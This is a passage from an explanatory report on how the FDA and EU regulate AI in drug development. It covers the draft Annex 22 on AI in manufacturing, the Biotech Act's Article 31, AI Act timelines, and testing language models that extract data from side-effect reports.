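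Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026) raises concerns about the FDA's use of AI, including its accuracy and whether one sponsor's confidential data is kept separate from another's. The law firm suggests that companies run their submissions through AI before filing and check letters from the FDA for reasoning that AI may have produced. If a question from the agency rests on a misreading, the sponsor can point to the correct page. But uploading an unpublished submission to an outside AI service could put the company's own confidential information at risk.

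### "Super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence"

The FDA's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "Super Intelligence" in November 2026 makes no substantive difference to sponsors. The FDA explains in its notice that the president's executive order applies to federal agencies and creates no new requirement for anyone who submits information to the FDA. Companies do not have to rename products or change labels. The agency will keep "artificial intelligence" when it quotes a statute or regulation that uses the term.

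The new term could confuse readers, because "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than any person, while in the FDA's documents it now also covers a camera system that checks how full a vial is. If the FDA finalises its AI guidance while the order is in force, the guidance's title will probably change too, so searching for both terms would help a company find the final version.

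## What rules and guidance is the EU adding?

European regulators are writing four documents on AI in medicines, all meant to be more specific than the joint principles. They don't plan to finalize any of them before 2027. The proposed European Biotech Act would also require the EMA to publish AI guidance and keep it up to date. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, is already in force but covers only part of drug development.

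The expected dates for the four documents come from EMA's minutes of a meeting on 16 June 2026.

| Measure | What it covers | Status | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex 22 to the manufacturing rules | AI in medicine factories | Draft, under revision after public consultation | Publication in early 2027 |
| Guidance on clinical development | AI in trials and in applications based on them | Early drafting | Consultation on a concept paper, workshop in early 2027, completion in 2027 |
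| Questions and answers on pharmacovigilance | AI in safety monitoring | Drafting, after a survey | Public consultation in the second quarter of 2027 |
| Annex on computerised systems | Software used in clinical trials | Drafting | Mature draft in late 2026 |
| Biotech Act, Article 31 | The EMA's duty to issue AI guidance | Under negotiation | Final positions of Parliament and the Council |
| AI Act | AI in general | In force, with some duties still to come | High-risk rules from December 2027 |

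### Annex 22 and the models it allows

AI in drug factories has so far come under Annex 11, a general text on computerised systems that regulators last substantively updated in 2011, according to European Pharmaceutical Review. Annex 22 would add rules written for machine learning. The EMA's working group of inspectors drafted it with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), according to RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*. PIC/S is an international network of inspectorates that includes the FDA. The public consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025, according to NSF's *Revised EU- PIC/S GMP on Documentation, Computer Systems and AI* (2025).

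Both annexes belong to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). The guide is not legislation, but EU law requires manufacturers to follow GMP, and inspectors use the guide to judge whether they do. Once final, Annex 22 will therefore have far more practical force than the joint principles.

The draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, applies to "critical applications", meaning uses with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Using the camera to check the fill level of Drug B's vials would be one example. For these uses, the draft would allow only models that are static, meaning their parameters no longer change once they are in use, and deterministic, meaning they give identical outputs for identical inputs.

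| Kind of model | Critical use | Non-critical use |
|---|---|---|
| Static and deterministic, such as a frozen image classifier | Allowed, if it meets the annex's requirements | Outside the annex |
| Keeps learning during use | Should not be used | Not addressed |
| Can give different outputs for the same input | Should not be used | Not addressed, except for generative AI |
| Generative AI, including large language models | Should not be used | Allowed, if qualified staff take responsibility for checking the outputs |

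The draft uses "probabilistic" to describe excluded outputs that can vary when the input is the same. A classifier that gives a vial a 92% chance of being underfilled is still deterministic if it returns 92% every time it is given the same image. A language model usually isn't deterministic, because it picks each word partly at random from likely candidates. An operator can turn off most of that randomness, and the model might then produce identical outputs. It would still be excluded, because the draft also excludes generative AI and large language models by name.

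Determinism makes a model easier to test, because an inspector can rerun a case and expect the same answer. But it doesn't make the model accurate. A camera never takes exactly the same picture of a vial twice, so a deterministic model can still accept one image and reject another that differs only by a reflection. The testing requirements matter more here than the restriction on model type.

### What the draft requires a manufacturer to test

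Before acceptance testing, someone who knows the production process has to approve a description of what the model will do and of every kind of input it may receive, including rare ones. For Drug B, these might include foam, air bubbles, tilted vials and a scratched camera lens. The manufacturer divides the inputs into subgroups where relevant, for example by production site or type of defect.

The process expert also sets the acceptance criteria in advance, and these must require the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. A manufacturer that has never measured how well its staff inspect vials would therefore have to measure this first. The comparison can be ambiguous. Suppose a batch of 10,000 vials contains 10 underfilled ones.

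| | Staff inspecting by eye | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| Share of underfilled vials detected | 80% | 95% |
| Share of good vials wrongly rejected | 0.5% | 2% |
| Underfilled vials missed per batch | 2 | 0.5 on average |
| Good vials wasted per batch | About 50 | About 200 |

The camera is safer for patients, but it does worse than the staff on one of the two measures. If a manufacturer applied the rule to each measure separately, the camera would fail. The final text could settle this by prioritizing errors that reach patients.

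Test data must cover all the subgroups, and each subgroup must be large enough to give adequate statistical confidence. This is difficult when defects are rare. To show with 95% confidence that the camera detects at least 95% of underfilled vials, the manufacturer would have to test it on 59 of them with no misses, or on 93 with one miss. Five subgroups would require at least 295 underfilled vials. At 10 per batch, normal production would take about 30 batches to supply them, even if they were spread evenly among the subgroups. Most manufacturers would probably underfill some vials on purpose. The drafters discourage generating test data with AI, which would be cheaper, and want a full justification from anyone who does it.

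The manufacturer must verify the labels on the test data, perhaps through independent checks by several experts or laboratory tests. For Drug B, staff could weigh each vial before and after filling, which would be more reliable than judging from a photograph.

The draft contains the rule on independent test data that the FDA and EMA left out of the joint principles, and details how to follow it. If the test data come from the same pool as the training data, the manufacturer must separate them before training starts. The developers must never have had access to the test set, no copies may exist outside its protected store, and an audit trail must log who opened it. A vial photographed for training can't normally be photographed again for the final test. In a small company, someone who might have seen the test data may work on training the model only alongside a colleague who has not.

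During testing, the manufacturer also has to record which features of the input led to each decision, using methods such as SHAP or a heat map where applicable. It has to review those features before approving the results. For Drug B, the review might show that the model relied on the printed label instead of the liquid's surface, and so could fail if the manufacturer replaced the printer.

Where applicable, the system logs the model's confidence score for each result. If the score is very low, the manufacturer should consider having the model return "undecided" instead of accepting or rejecting the vial. Staff could then measure that vial by hand.

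Once the model is in use, the manufacturer has to monitor its performance and its inputs. After any change to the model, the system or the process, including a change to the physical objects the model examines, the manufacturer has to decide whether to repeat the test, and has to fully justify a decision not to repeat it.

A manufacturer may test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but it must then monitor that person's training and performance as it would for any manual task. Depending on the risk, someone may have to review every output. This is better than merely requiring human oversight, because the person can also fail. It also removes much of the incentive to add a nominal human check to save on testing.

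### The argument over generative AI in factories

The consultation brought in about 1,300 comments, according to EMA's notes of its February 2026 meeting with industry. At that meeting, industry associations asked for a more flexible approach that would let manufacturers use generative AI and large language models even in critical applications, if a robust risk-based framework supported it. The regulators took no position and passed the request to the people revising the annex.

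The EMA later held a workshop on the idea on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Its event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, states that the consultation had suggested support for potentially allowing these technologies. The drafting group asked AI experts what controls would make that safe, particularly "guardrails". These limit or check a model's output, for example by rejecting a summary that contains a number not found in the source document.

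Industry has a reasonable case. A language model could read a completed batch record and list missing signatures and unexplained deviations, while the quality unit still reads the whole record before releasing the batch. The quality unit could then catch problems the model missed, and a false alarm would waste only a few minutes. Yet the draft would probably rule out this use, because releasing a batch is critical and the tool is a language model. That is hard to reconcile with the second joint principle, which says controls should be proportionate to risk and that the risk depends on how a company uses the model.

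The arrangement is safe only if staff keep reading every record as carefully as before. After a year of accurate lists, they may start reading only the list. Dratsch and colleagues' experiment with radiologists showed how strong that temptation can be. A guardrail would help only partly. It can catch an invented number by checking each number in the list against the batch record, but it can't catch a deviation that the model leaves out, because the list then has no entry to check.

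The EMA asked the experts how reliably guardrails can prevent, detect or contain hallucinations, how much human oversight is still necessary with them in place, and how a manufacturer can keep them effective after the underlying model changes. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough, and whether some uses would need so many safeguards that they would be impractical.

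Controlling suppliers may be the hardest problem. Many manufacturers would use a language model that runs on another company's servers, and the supplier might update it without telling them. The draft's rules on change control depend on the manufacturer knowing when a model changes. The EMA asked how manufacturers that rely on cloud services could still see changes and carry out independent audits.

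A sensible compromise would be to allow a language model as an additional check if the manufacturer keeps the existing human review and measures whether that review still catches errors. The exclusion could remain for uses where nobody would notice a mistake before the medicine reached patients. In either case, it would be reasonable to require frozen models and contractual control over updates.

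In February, the EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026, but by June the expected date was early 2027. Brendan Cuddy of the EMA told a 2026 industry conference that the review of the comments was complete, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations*. Scilife, which sells quality management software, reports that the inspectors' work plan called for sending the final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026. That would be consistent with publication in early 2027. Until then, manufacturers can safely prepare for the testing requirements, which would make sense for any model, but the ban on generative AI could still change.

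### Guidance on clinical trials and safety monitoring

Work on clinical development is at a much earlier stage. Gabriel Westman of the Swedish Medical Products Agency told industry in June that regulators were still deciding what the guidance should cover. They would first consult the public on a concept paper and then write the guidance, aiming to finish in 2027. According to EMA's notes, participants discussed covering applications both to run a trial and to market a medicine. Covering both would help sponsors, because the same model often matters at both stages. Drug A's sponsor, for example, needs permission to send low-risk participants home during the trial, and will later have to explain any reactions the model missed.

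At the meeting, industry asked about risk categories, validation, documentation, oversight throughout a model's life, and systems that continue to adapt. The EMA's 2024 reflection paper already covers most of these subjects, though often in general terms. The 2027 target looks optimistic because a workshop is planned for early that year, and a draft guideline would normally need its own consultation after the one on the concept paper.

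For pharmacovigilance, the EMA has chosen a series of questions and answers instead of a conventional guideline, which lets regulators add answers for new kinds of cases without reopening the whole document. Human oversight ranked first in early results from a May 2026 survey of companies and regulators about what to include. Industry's list also included performance monitoring, transparency and what inspectors will expect. Guidance on inspectors' expectations would be especially useful because a company may not have met with a regulator about its model before an inspection.

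A public consultation should follow in spring 2027. The text will cover human and veterinary medicines.

The annex on computerised systems will add to the rules on good clinical practice. Regulators expected to have a mature draft, though not necessarily a published text, in late 2026. The annex matters for AI because a model in a trial depends on other software, such as the systems that would supply Drug A's model with laboratory values and receive its ratings.

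The EU has not set a date for any document on AI in nonclinical studies. In June, regulators were still discussing whether to add one, and asked the EMA's Luis Pinheiro to find out what the working party on nonclinical subjects was planning. The gap matters because the EMA and FDA hope AI will reduce animal testing, and a company that wants to replace an animal study with a model's prediction will need to know what evidence is enough.

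### What Article 31 of the Biotech Act would require

On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed the Biotech Act, a regulation on health biotechnology that covers matters such as funding, patents and clinical trials. Under Article 31 of the proposal, as published by the Council of the EU, the EMA "shall publish and regularly update, as appropriate, non-binding guidance" on advanced technologies, including AI, in the development of medicines. The guidance would cover preclinical research, clinical trials, manufacturing and monitoring after authorisation. The EMA would have to publish separate guidance on using AI in the authorisation procedures.

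The duty would bind the EMA, which would have to issue guidance for every phase. It would therefore be legally required to produce the missing guidance on nonclinical studies, although Article 31 sets no deadline for it. Sponsors could still depart from the guidance, as they can from the joint principles. Regulators confirmed in February that the article also covers veterinary medicines.

Article 31 would also require the EMA to get the agreement of the Commission, including its AI Office, which helps to enforce the AI Act, on the text of its guidance. Guidance on clinical trials would also need the agreement of the groups that the EMA has to consult, as appropriate, on trials, medical devices and AI. All the guidance would have to be fully coherent with the AI Act. These requirements should make sponsors less likely to receive contradictory advice from different parts of the EU. They could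 also slow every update, since a change that the EMA's scientists consider urgent might have to wait for several other bodies to approve it. The question-and-answer format chosen for pharmacovigilance would lose some of its advantage if each new answer had to go through that process.

The proposal would also address AI in trials more directly, by adding an Article 27e to the Clinical Trials Regulation. In the recitals, which explain a law's purpose but don't create duties by themselves, the Commission states that sponsors are responsible for evaluating the risk AI tools pose to patients, based on guidelines. It also warns that untested systems "may introduce gender and other biases", a risk the joint principles don't cover.

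The Commission also wants to allow regulatory sandboxes for trials. In a sandbox, regulators let a sponsor test a new method under supervision, even though the method can't meet every requirement of a normal application. Articles 32 and 33 would support trusted environments for testing AI-based innovations. They would also support projects that improve the quality of data for training and testing models. If a project improved an organisation's dataset, the organisation would have to make it available to others on fair terms.

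Parliament and the Council, where member state governments meet, both have to approve the regulation. On 16 June 2026, health ministers agreed their position on a companion directive about genetically modified micro-organisms and the processing of organs. They held only a first policy debate on the regulation itself, which contains Article 31 (Agence Europe, *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*). The main public disagreement was over the Commission's plan to give certain new biotechnology medicines an extra 12 months of protection from competition (Euronews, *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate*, 2026).

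Member state officials were due to review the clinical trial changes on 9 and 10 July, starting with general principles and authorisation procedures, and could propose amendments until 17 July, according to a Council of the EU planning note. In Parliament, the amendments to the draft report by Vytenis Povilas Andriukaitis and Wouter Beke are numbered up to at least 857, according to the title of the European Parliament's *AMENDMENTS*. Neither institution appears to have adopted a final position on the regulation since then, so the wording of Article 31 could still change.

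The EMA told companies in February that work on AI guidance would begin before the act's adoption. In June it said that the answers on pharmacovigilance would contribute to what Article 31 requires. If the negotiations failed, the planned documents would probably still appear, because regulators have already put them in their work plans.

### When the AI Act applies to drug development

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies to AI across the economy. It entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. According to Osborne Clarke's *EU pharma regulators publish annual AI observatory report* (2026), AI literacy duties and bans on certain uses began to apply in February 2025, and obligations for general-purpose models followed that August. The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, whose developers must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation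 and logs, allow for human oversight, and ensure accuracy and cybersecurity.

The act's research exemption may cover much of the AI used in drug development. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with their output. The exemption is not limited to universities, so a model that a drug company builds only to analyse its own trial plausibly qualifies.

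The word "sole" limits the exemption considerably. Under Recital 25, any other AI system remains subject to the act even when someone uses it for research, so a general chatbot does not become exempt because a scientist uses it to summarise trial data. Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development of an AI system before it goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. A developer who tries a system on patients before selling it can't rely on Article 2(8) for that trial.

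A system that is not exempt can count as high-risk in two main ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is itself a product, or a safety component of one, under the laws listed in Annex I, if an outside body must also assess the product before sale. Annex I includes the EU laws on medical devices and diagnostic tests, but not the laws on medicines. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include selecting job applicants and assigning priorities to emergency patients, but not developing medicines.

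The table applies these provisions to some invented cases and to examples used earlier. They are interpretations, not decisions by a regulator or court.

| System | Research exemption | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| A model that Drug A's sponsor builds only for its trial | Probably | No, while it remains exempt |
| The same model, sold to hospitals after approval to guide treatment | No | Yes, if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment |
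| The camera that checks Drug B's vials | No, because it is for routine production | Probably not |
| A general chatbot that summarises trial data | No | Not normally |
| A commercial system that infers emotions from patients' faces, used in a depression trial | No, if its developer also sells it for other purposes | Probably, because emotion recognition is listed in Annex III |

Sponsors are most likely to overlook the second case. Software that helps a doctor decide on diagnosis or treatment usually needs an outside assessment under medical device law. If Drug A can be used safely only with the model, the sponsor should plan for high-risk status from the start, because the required documentation will be difficult to reconstruct after the trial. The act also exempts some listed systems from high-risk status, for example if they perform only a narrow procedural task, but not if they profile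 people. Emotion recognition does not include detecting physical states such as pain or fatigue, which trials are more likely to measure.

Providers of AI systems that are not high-risk may still have duties. If a system interacts directly with people, Article 50 requires its provider to design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This could apply to a commercial chatbot that answers trial participants' questions.

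"High-risk" in the AI Act also means something different from risk in medicines regulation. A model that measures tumours for a trial's main result could be exempt from the act and still have high regulatory impact for the EMA. The company would then have to give the EMA its full test results. Some uses may be high-risk under the act, as Osborne Clarke notes, but the rules on medicines will be stricter for most models in drug development.

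### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The high-risk rules were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices a year later. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the EU's digital laws, postponed both dates.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
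| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

For medicines, the delay matters mainly where an AI tool is also a medical device. If Drug A's sponsor began selling its model to hospitals in early 2028, the high-risk rules would not yet apply. Under the act's transitional provisions, if a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules take effect, they generally apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. The sponsor would still have to comply with medical device law. The sponsor would also be unwise to design the model around the transition, since retraining it on new patients might count as a significant change.

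The research exemption did not depend on these dates, and the delay does not affect the EMA's power to ask for evidence. Regulators wanted a fuller analysis of the effects on medicines, and in June the Network Data Steering Group asked Commission staff to prepare one based on the final text.

### The group meant to prevent contradictions

At the same June meeting, the steering group endorsed a new AI guidance coordination group. It will oversee a roadmap of planned documents, help the drafting teams work together, and check that their texts fit EU legislation. The roadmap should show whether each document covers human medicines, veterinary medicines or both.

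The EMA's reflection paper and the draft Annex 22 are already inconsistent. The reflection paper allows a company to use a test set only once, but the draft requires a manufacturer to record how many times it has used its test data, which implies that repeated use may be acceptable. The draft also uses "validation" in both its machine learning sense and its regulatory one, although the reflection paper had pointed out the difference.

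Regulators also identified a possible overlap between Annex 22 and planned general guidance on good machine learning practice. They asked Pinheiro to arrange a discussion with manufacturing experts around the time of the July workshop. They accepted that some older guidance may need revising later.

The coordination group can point out a contradiction but can't resolve one by itself, and the EMA's scientific committees will still adopt the final guidance. Members of the steering group wanted the coordination group to coordinate rather than make decisions, and they worried that too few experts might have time for the work. Annex 22 will be an early test of the arrangement, because its drafters finished their consultation eight months before the coordination group received its mandate.

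## Are ten general principles enough, especially for generative AI?

Companies and their advisers mostly welcomed the ten joint principles and then asked for something more specific. Two days after the principles came out, Sassmannshausen (2026) reported in *EU and US Regulators Reach Landmark Accord on AI Principles* that the European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA) had called them a "positive and important step toward global regulatory convergence". EFPIA also said that the principles do not fundamentally change how European companies use AI. It saw a benefit in having a common language, which should make it easier to use the same tools in several countries and to discuss them with regulators.

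The law firm McGuireWoods sees the principles as a sign of guidance to come. PharmaSource's *AI Governance in Pharma* says the two-page document "raised eyebrows" in an industry used to dense regulatory texts. An interviewee in Applied Clinical Trials (2026) thought regulators had been "very clear" about how to use AI, but that description fits the agencies' longer papers better than the principles.

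The most pointed criticism comes from a consultancy, ProductLife Group. Its *Operationalising EMA FDA AI principles* argues that companies may interpret terms such as "risk-based" and "governance" differently and still claim compliance. The firm advises drug companies, so it has an interest in finding a gap, but this one is real. Suppose two companies use the same language model to read side-effect reports. One has staff check every field, and the other has them check one report in 50. Both can call their oversight "proportionate", and the principles contain no threshold that would show which company is wrong, nor any penalty. Health Action International, a public-interest group, raised a similar problem with the EMA's draft reflection paper in 2023.

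### The case for a general text

AI changes faster than regulators can write guidance, as CIOMS, the medical council that studied AI in pharmacovigilance, found while preparing its report. According to Bryant (2026), in *Leap of fAIth*, its working group first met in May 2022, about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The group had been writing for companies that trained their own models on their own data, and it rewrote most of the text when general-purpose models arrived. The final version, from December 2025, is based on seven principles because the group expected prescriptive advice to go out of date quickly.

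The joint principles have the same advantage, since their definition of AI covers language models and AI agents without naming either.

A general text also suits uses that need different things. *From benchmark accuracy to pharmacological credibility*, an academic opinion paper, argues that researchers who use AI to find new uses for existing drugs rely too much on accuracy scores, since a model can give a high probability to a link that makes no biological sense. It calls for models that explain the mechanism. This is reasonable for a model that proposes a treatment, but pointless for one that copies a patient's age from a doctor's letter, because anyone can check the letter. The joint principles accommodate both uses because developers only have to consider explainability, but for the same reason they don't ensure that developers meet the stricter standard where it is needed.

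Finally, two agencies can agree on a short text more easily than on a long one. The FDA and EMA work under different laws, so they would have had to reconcile every extra detail.

### What companies asked for

Three weeks after the principles appeared, six industry associations told the EMA what they still needed. They wanted practical guidance with templates, checklists or examples of the evidence, validation and documentation that regulators expect. They also wanted the guidance to consider small and medium-sized companies, which are less able to hire specialists to interpret a general text. On generative AI, they had three questions:

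- Which uses are acceptable in regulatory submissions?
- What should a company disclose when it uses content that AI generated?
- Where is the boundary between a decision-support tool and software that other laws regulate, such as a medical device?

The regulators took no position on these points. They warned the associations not to expect too much detail, because sponsors and applicants are ultimately responsible for following the rules and many issues depend on context. They said guidance can suggest approaches, but "very detailed rules may not be feasible".

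This would be a good answer to a request for detailed rules, but the associations had asked for templates and examples. Examples are not binding, and they can show how the context changed the result. Regulators could also give a provisional answer to the first question on generative AI, such as a short list of uses they have already seen and accepted.

The CIOMS report shows that guidance can combine principles with practical detail. It has eight worked cases and a grid that sets each of the seven principles against five phases in the life of an AI system, from specification to routine use. Bryant describes the grid as a diagnostic tool more than a pass-or-fail checklist, so a company can go ahead with a limited pilot if it knows what is missing and is working on it. Attendance at three webinars on the report shows clear demand for this kind of help, with more than 1,700 people from 105 countries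 taking part, according to CIOMS's *Newsletter # 54* (2026). But the report took over three years, runs to more than 180 pages and covers only pharmacovigilance. The FDA and EMA could not have produced guidance as detailed for every phase of a medicine's life in a few months.

### A hard case: a language model that reads side-effect reports

Suppose a company receives 1,000 medical reports a week and uses a general-purpose language model to fill in the safety record for each one, including the patient's age, the medicine, the reaction, the dates and the outcome. The model runs on a vendor's servers, and the vendor updates it from time to time.

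A worked case in the CIOMS report is very similar. A drug company tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could extract data from source documents, using a template that listed the fields and gave hints about where to find them. Software then matched the answers to permitted values. Four experienced professionals, assigned at random, processed cases either entirely by hand or starting from fields the model had filled in.

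The model saved an estimated 20 minutes per case, or 39%. On average, staff had to correct 2.4 of the 69.4 data points in a case, or about 3.5%. The model's match scores, which measured how well it extracted the fields, ranged from 85% to 100% for clinical studies but from 60% to 100% for patient support programmes, which companies run to help people use a medicine. The time saving is a rough estimate because it is based on only four professionals, and the corrections count only the mistakes that people noticed.

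Other studies suggest that performance depends heavily on the task. *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model* tested OpenAI's o4-mini on Swedish incident reports, with instructions but no extra training. The model matched pharmacists' judgments on whether a medication error was involved in 192 of 200 reports, but chose the right subcategory only 76.5% of the time.

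Connecting a drug with an event is harder still. Katz et al (2026) tested software that had to find both in clinical notes and link them. It scored 0.455 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of real events found with the share of findings that were right. The linking step limited its performance most. *From Text to Signal* (2026) reports that AI agents could reliably tag suspected drugs in medical articles, but sometimes merged two cancer drugs into one entry or left out a drug when the article only implied that it was responsible.

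Several of these tests used models that newer ones outperform, so a system built today would probably make fewer mistakes. The difference in error rates between tasks is likely to last longer than the exact rates, because a report often doesn't state which drug its author suspected.

### What the company can document

The sixth joint principle, on data documentation, is easy to follow for the reports themselves. The company can keep the original document, the prompt, the model's answer and any correction by staff. It can't document the text used to train the model, because the vendor keeps that secret.

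The FDA and EMA do not explain whether the sixth principle covers that text. A company could argue that the principle applies only to the data the company feeds into the model. This is harder to argue under the tenth principle, which lists "underlying data" among the things to explain to users and patients. In its draft guidance, the FDA also asks what data a pre-trained model learned from. For now, a company may only be able to answer that the vendor won't disclose it.

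CIOMS takes a more workable approach, asking for details of the training data only for components built specifically for the task. For a ready-made model, a company should disclose the exact version, the date of access and any custom settings. For generative AI, it should also disclose its standard prompts and how software processes the text before and after it goes through the model.

If the vendor doesn't disclose how it trained the model, the company has to rely more on its own tests. The lack of disclosure also makes testing harder, because the company can't rule out data leakage. Doctors publish many case reports, and the vendor may have trained the model on the same ones the company uses to test it. The company should therefore test the model on unpublished reports that it received after the vendor finished training it.

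### Testing a model whose answers vary

A language model can give different answers to the same request, so CIOMS treats stability as a separate measure of performance. Stability means how similar the answers are when someone repeats the analysis. CIOMS points out that fixing the random numbers used to generate the answers may be impossible with a vendor's proprietary model, and that doing so doesn't make the underlying system more stable.

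Rewording a question can also change whether a language model answers it correctly. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested language models on questions about patients' records, asking each question in two versions with the same meaning. The best model, Llama 3.1, answered 95.3% of the first versions correctly, but in 38 of 1,664 pairs (2.3%) it got one version right and the other wrong. A company that tested only one version of each question would not have found this inconsistency.

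Two models with the same average score can have very different problems. Suppose each extracts the right reaction 95% of the time. The first always misreads the same 5% of reports, perhaps because they contain handwriting. The second has a 5% chance of misreading any report. If the company runs each report three times and takes the majority answer, the first model stays at 95%, but the second rises to 99.3% if its errors are independent. Repetition is therefore a simple remedy for the second model, but the first needs a different way of handling the reports it misreads. To find out which kind of model it has, the company must run the same test reports several times.

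The eighth principle allows for all this, since it calls for metrics suited to the context of use. A company with experienced statisticians would probably work out what that requires, but a smaller one might run the test once and report 95%.

### Noticing a vendor's update

The ninth principle sets no monitoring schedule, so a company that checks its model every three months would comply with the wording. If the vendor changed the model the day after a check, the company would process about 13,000 reports with the changed model before the next check.

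The tenth principle includes "updates" in the information for users and patients, but a company can't report updates it doesn't know about. None of the principles mentions vendors or a duty for them to announce changes. Bryant, who manages AI platforms at the software company ArisGlobal, warns that a model that looks unchanged may have a new prompt or version.

CIOMS suggests keeping a set of inputs with known correct outputs and rerunning it whenever the system changes. This assumes that the company knows about the change, so running the set every day would be safer. Suppose that normal variation in the model's output changes two or three of 200 answers from one day to the next. If 30 change one morning, the company can suspect an unannounced update. It can then stop using the model and read the new reports by hand while it investigates.

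The company should also record the model version with every extraction, if the vendor provides it, so that it can find and reprocess the affected reports. A contract can also require the vendor to give advance notice of model changes and let the company stay on a fixed version while it tests the next one. The drug company in the CIOMS case used a locked model and planned to test each new version before release. But vendors eventually withdraw old versions, so locking a model only delays the change. In drug factories, the EU's draft Annex 22 would avoid the problem by keeping language models out of critical uses.

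The CIOMS case provides little evidence on whether these measures work. It was a proof of concept, and the grid lists the three phases from pre-deployment to routine use as not applicable. The example closest to this hard case therefore ends before the stage at which a vendor's update would cause problems.

### Whether people catch the mistakes

The usual safeguard is to have a person check the output, and in the CIOMS case people checked everything. The time saved suggests how closely they could check. If the 20 minutes saved was 39% of the original time, an assisted case took about 31 minutes, or about 27 seconds for each data point, including the time to read the report.

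The number of reports makes this hard to sustain. The FDA's database received more than two million reports of suspected side effects in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2011, according to *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (2026). At 31 minutes each, they would take about a million hours of work.

Reviewers also catch a smaller share of errors as the model improves. CIOMS warns that people are more likely to miss very rare errors than frequent ones, and that a language model's fabrications can be coherent and convincing. As a made-up example, suppose a model makes three mistakes per case and reviewers catch 80% of them, leaving 0.6 per case. A better model makes only 0.3 mistakes per case, but reviewers have come to trust it and catch only half, leaving 0.15. Errors in the final records fall by a factor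 of four, although the model's mistakes fell by a factor of ten. A company that assumed reviewers would still catch 80% would expect only 0.06 errors per case, less than half the actual number.

Omissions are the hardest mistakes to see. In the CIOMS case, the software extracted key terms and highlighted them in the source document. The highlights help a reader quickly confirm what the model found, but they may draw attention away from something it missed, such as a second drug.

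Some systems have the opposite problem and raise too many false alarms. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy*, a review of research on cancer treatment, describes a comparison in which a language model detected about 95% of the side effects. Because the side effects were rare, only about 15% of its alarms were right, so a reviewer would have to read nearly seven alarms to find one real case. The review concludes that such output is best used to decide what people should look at first.

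Bryant argues that a reviewer is one control among several, and that human oversight counts as evidence only if someone also measures the reviewer's judgement. ArisGlobal sells AI for this work, but the argument holds regardless of who makes it. CIOMS suggests measuring reviewers' judgement by inserting simulated errors in a training environment. If reviewers find 60 of 100 planted errors, the company can roughly estimate what share of real ones they miss.

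Companies will probably not keep checking every extraction. Bryant expects a year of reliable results for a given field to justify checking only the extractions with low confidence scores, but adds that regulators have not said whether they would accept this. The plan depends on those scores, and CIOMS says that companies must make sure they are valid. Because a model can give a high score to something it invented, the company should also check a random sample of the high-confidence answers. If it finds no errors in 500 of them, it can be 95% sure that the error rate is below about 0.6%, provided the people checking the sample don't miss any.

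ACRO suggests publishing anonymised cases, including unsuccessful ones. This would be especially useful here because regulators could use the cases to show when partial review is enough, without setting a universal limit.

### Agents that carry out several steps

Researchers are already testing groups of AI agents for more difficult parts of pharmacovigilance. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* describes a system meant to judge whether a drug caused the reaction in a report. In earlier experiments, off-the-shelf language models had persistent trouble with the questions about timing, other possible causes and objective evidence in the Naranjo algorithm, a standard questionnaire for this judgement. In MARCA, each agent has access to information that experts have selected, so it doesn't depend only on what the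 model learned in training.

Errors can build up over several steps. If an analysis has five steps and each is right 97% of the time, all five will be right in about 86% of cases, assuming the errors are independent, which in practice they often aren't. Suppose the first agent lists the patient's medicines but leaves out an antibiotic. The second looks for other drugs that could explain the rash and correctly finds none on the list. The third gives the company's medicine a high score as the likely cause, and the fourth writes a clear narrative to match. Every agent after the first did its job properly, so a person who reads only the narrative has no reason to doubt it. CIOMS calls such chains "cascading failures" and recommends having a plan for them, but gives little detail.

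Some of the joint principles apply well to AI agents. The sixth calls for a record of "analytical decisions", which for an agent would mean logging each step, the documents it retrieved and the reasons it gave. Under the eighth, the company would have to test the whole chain, as with other linked models.

The fourth principle, on context of use, is harder to apply because an agent may choose its own steps and may handle two similar reports differently. The company would instead have to define limits, such as which databases the agent may search and which decisions it may not make. The principles also include no guidance on when a person should intervene. For the antibiotic, a check after the first step would be far more useful than one at the end, because everything else depends on the list of medicines.

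Researchers can design such systems to involve people from the start. *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework for Identification of Cutaneous Immune-Related Adverse Events* (2026) evaluates a group of agents that searches clinical notes for skin reactions to cancer immunotherapy, with a person involved in the process. Under the second joint principle, a company using such a system would decide how large a role that person plays based on its own risk assessment.

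### Alleged omissions, checked against the wording

Some subjects that seem missing from the principles appear there in different words. The table compares six of them with the principles' closest wording.

| Subject | Closest wording in the principles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | "Technologies used to generate or analyse evidence" | Included, but with no specific advice |
| Human oversight | "Oversight" (second principle) and "human-AI interactions" (eighth) | Included, but no one has to check individual outputs |
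| Bias | "Ethical" values, "fit-for-use" data and "generalisability" | Only implied |
| Outside vendors | Governance and quality management throughout the life cycle | Only implied |
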